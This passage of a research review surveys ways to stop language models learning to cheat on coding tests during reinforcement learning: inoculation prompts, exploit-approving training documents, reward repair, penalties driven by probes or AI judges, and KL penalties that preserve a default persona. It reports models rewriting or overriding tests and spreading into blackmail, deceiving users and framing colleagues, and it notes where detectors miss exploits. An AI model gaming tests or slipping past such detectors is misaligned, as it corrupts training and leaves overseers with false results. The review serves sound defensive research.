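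Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model. They gave it 103 coding problems with wrong tests and hints about how to get past them. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat on measures of misbehavior such as blackmail, deceiving users and framing a colleague. However, Jose and Stastny report that a replication at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

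Evidence that inoculation stops the exploit itself is mixed. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues told two models during reinforcement learning exactly how to override the test. The models cheated almost every time with this instruction and almost never without it. But honest success in Qwen2.5-7B fell early in training and only partly recovered, presumably because it spent so much of training cheating.

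*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) reports less success with inoculation on harder programming problems from LeetCode. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. Inoculation kept cheating low in some runs, but in others the model learned to cheat almost always. The most protective instruction described the loophole, but it also reduced the model's coding performance the most.

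### Teaching approval in advance

If an instruction can make cheating seem acceptable, earlier training might make it seem acceptable throughout all later training. Jose and Stastny tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 AI-written documents mixed with ordinary web text. The documents presented exploits as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

The model seemed to accept the idea. It defended exploits in debates and judged its own exploits more favorably than the original model did. But after reinforcement learning on the exploitable tests, it misbehaved more widely than a model that had never seen the documents. Its average misbehavior score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. It also learned to cheat sooner. Inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning still helped,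 though one worked unreliably.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. When they wrote documents linking cheating to an unrelated trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, the model showed more of that preference after it learned to cheat. They tested one model in one environment, and more or better documents might work. Still, asking a model what it thinks of cheating seems a poor way to predict what it will learn from exploits.

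### Making the exploit stop paying

Repairing the reward can remove an exploit that the model has already copied. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, an exploit rose from 1% of answers to 91% because honest success started at only 0.1%. If that exploit had received no reward, it would have fallen to about 0.04%. Real training might not reduce it that much, but it would at least push the rate down.

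Developers can sometimes close a loophole with a simple fix, such as storing the tests where the model cannot change them, as Khalifa and colleagues recommend. Jose and Stastny patched the loopholes in their environment, and models trained on the patched version misbehaved less than those that had learned to cheat. However, developers can only patch loopholes they know about, and restricting access to files cannot prevent some exploits, such as false reports that please the user.

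A developer who can't repair the reward may still be able to detect the exploit and penalize it. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning it on traces that included exploits. The reward was 1 for an honest success, 0 for a failure, and 1 − d for an exploit, where the deduction d was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three deductions held cheating below 20%, and honest success continued to improve. Larger deductions worked better and also reduced cheating elsewhere. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

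Telling the model not to change the test also kept cheating below 20%, but it reduced honest success much more. Honest success leveled off near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a stern one. Removing the exploits before fine-tuning worked best, with honest success of about 78%, but someone first had to check every trace against the true reward.

A small deduction for cheating can work if honest attempts usually succeed. Suppose a model can only choose between cheating, which always passes, and trying honestly, which passes with probability h. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and cheating incurs a deduction d, cheating earns less on average when d is greater than 1 − h. A deduction of 0.25 is just enough when honest attempts succeed 78% of the time, but it has to exceed 0.6 when they succeed 40% of the time.

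If the model never solves a problem honestly, partly reducing the reward for an exploit may have no effect. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so an exploit that is the only passing answer gets the same score whether its reward is 1 or 0.25, assuming there is no separate reward for formatting. To discourage the exploit, the developer has to reward it less than a failed answer.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show that success with honest solutions can delay or prevent a model's return to cheating. They let two small models rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems. The models first tried to cheat and mostly failed, then tried honest solutions, and finally returned to cheating with a method that worked. With easier problems, one model never returned to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each training step, both models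 returned to it sooner.

### How good does the detector have to be?

Wong and colleagues compared penalizing answers that contained detected exploits with screening those answers out of training. Without either method, Qwen3-4B cheated on about 79% of problems. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%. Screening left some cheating because the model still got rewards for correct answers in which it had also tried to replace the tests.

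Imperfect detectors gave uneven results. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy, combined with penalties, left an average cheating rate of 15% because one run learned the exploit anyway. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, was 80% accurate but prevented cheating completely. An AI judge was right only about half the time during training, yet penalties based on it gave some protection because it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. The judge's many false alarms also made the model worse at learning to code.

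Wu and Tang's detector needs no examples of the exploit. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, with one sentence describing a shortcut and the other an honest effort. They used 60 pairs to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished the two, and checked it on the other 20. During training, they reduced the reward of answers that matched this pattern more strongly than the group's average. This suppressed cheating more robustly than altering the model's activity while it generated answers. But the method might also penalize legitimate shortcuts, and the pattern might not match what a person does when gaming a task.

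### Holding the model to its original behavior

The usual KL penalty restrains exploits by restraining all change, including improvement. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, restrict change only where the model is not learning the task. They train the model under a system prompt that tells it to act as a programmer, and penalize changes in how it responds without that prompt:

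training loss + w × KL(π ‖ π₀), with the KL measured without the system prompt

They reason that a model has a default persona, its usual way of responding, which influences its behavior under every prompt. If training does not change this persona, new habits should spread less. They tested the method on Qwen3-4B in the environment that Wong and colleagues built. The table gives results under the programmer prompt.

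| | Problems solved correctly | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With the usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| With the default persona preserved | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The method also eliminated cheating under three other prompts. After ordinary training, the model cheated 53.6% of the time even under a prompt that forbade it. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference between 45.4% and 44.2% is within that variation.

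The developer doesn't have to recognize the exploit, but the original model has to be free of it. Qwen3-4B almost never cheated before this training. If a model had already learned to edit tests from human demonstrations, that might be part of its usual behavior, and the penalty would then help preserve it. A developer could instead use a copy saved before the model was trained on those demonstrations, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

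The method also works differently in fine-tuning, where the data demonstrates the exploit directly. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on exploits under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but cheating under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%. The penalty would therefore not help a company that used the same prompt for training and for customers.

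*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* instead penalizes changes in how the model predicts the text of the prompt, but not changes in its answers. In three tasks, this kept the cheating rate under 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. The method also works without detecting exploits.

### What the developer has to identify first

| Remedy | What the developer has to identify | Tested on human-written data? |
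|---|---|---|
| Removing exploits before fine-tuning | Each exploit in the data | Not in these experiments |
| Inoculation prompting | The kind of exploit, but not each case | Yes, on toxic replies and restaurant reviews |
| Repairing the reward | The loophole | No |
| Penalizing or screening out exploits | Each exploit during training, at least roughly | No |
| Preserving the default persona | Nothing about the exploit, but a clean original model | No |

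The lack of human data may be less of a problem for the rewards and penalties than it seems. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and an edited test gets the same reward whether the model learned the trick from a person or found it alone. Human data matters more for inoculation, because one instruction may not describe all the tricks that people use.
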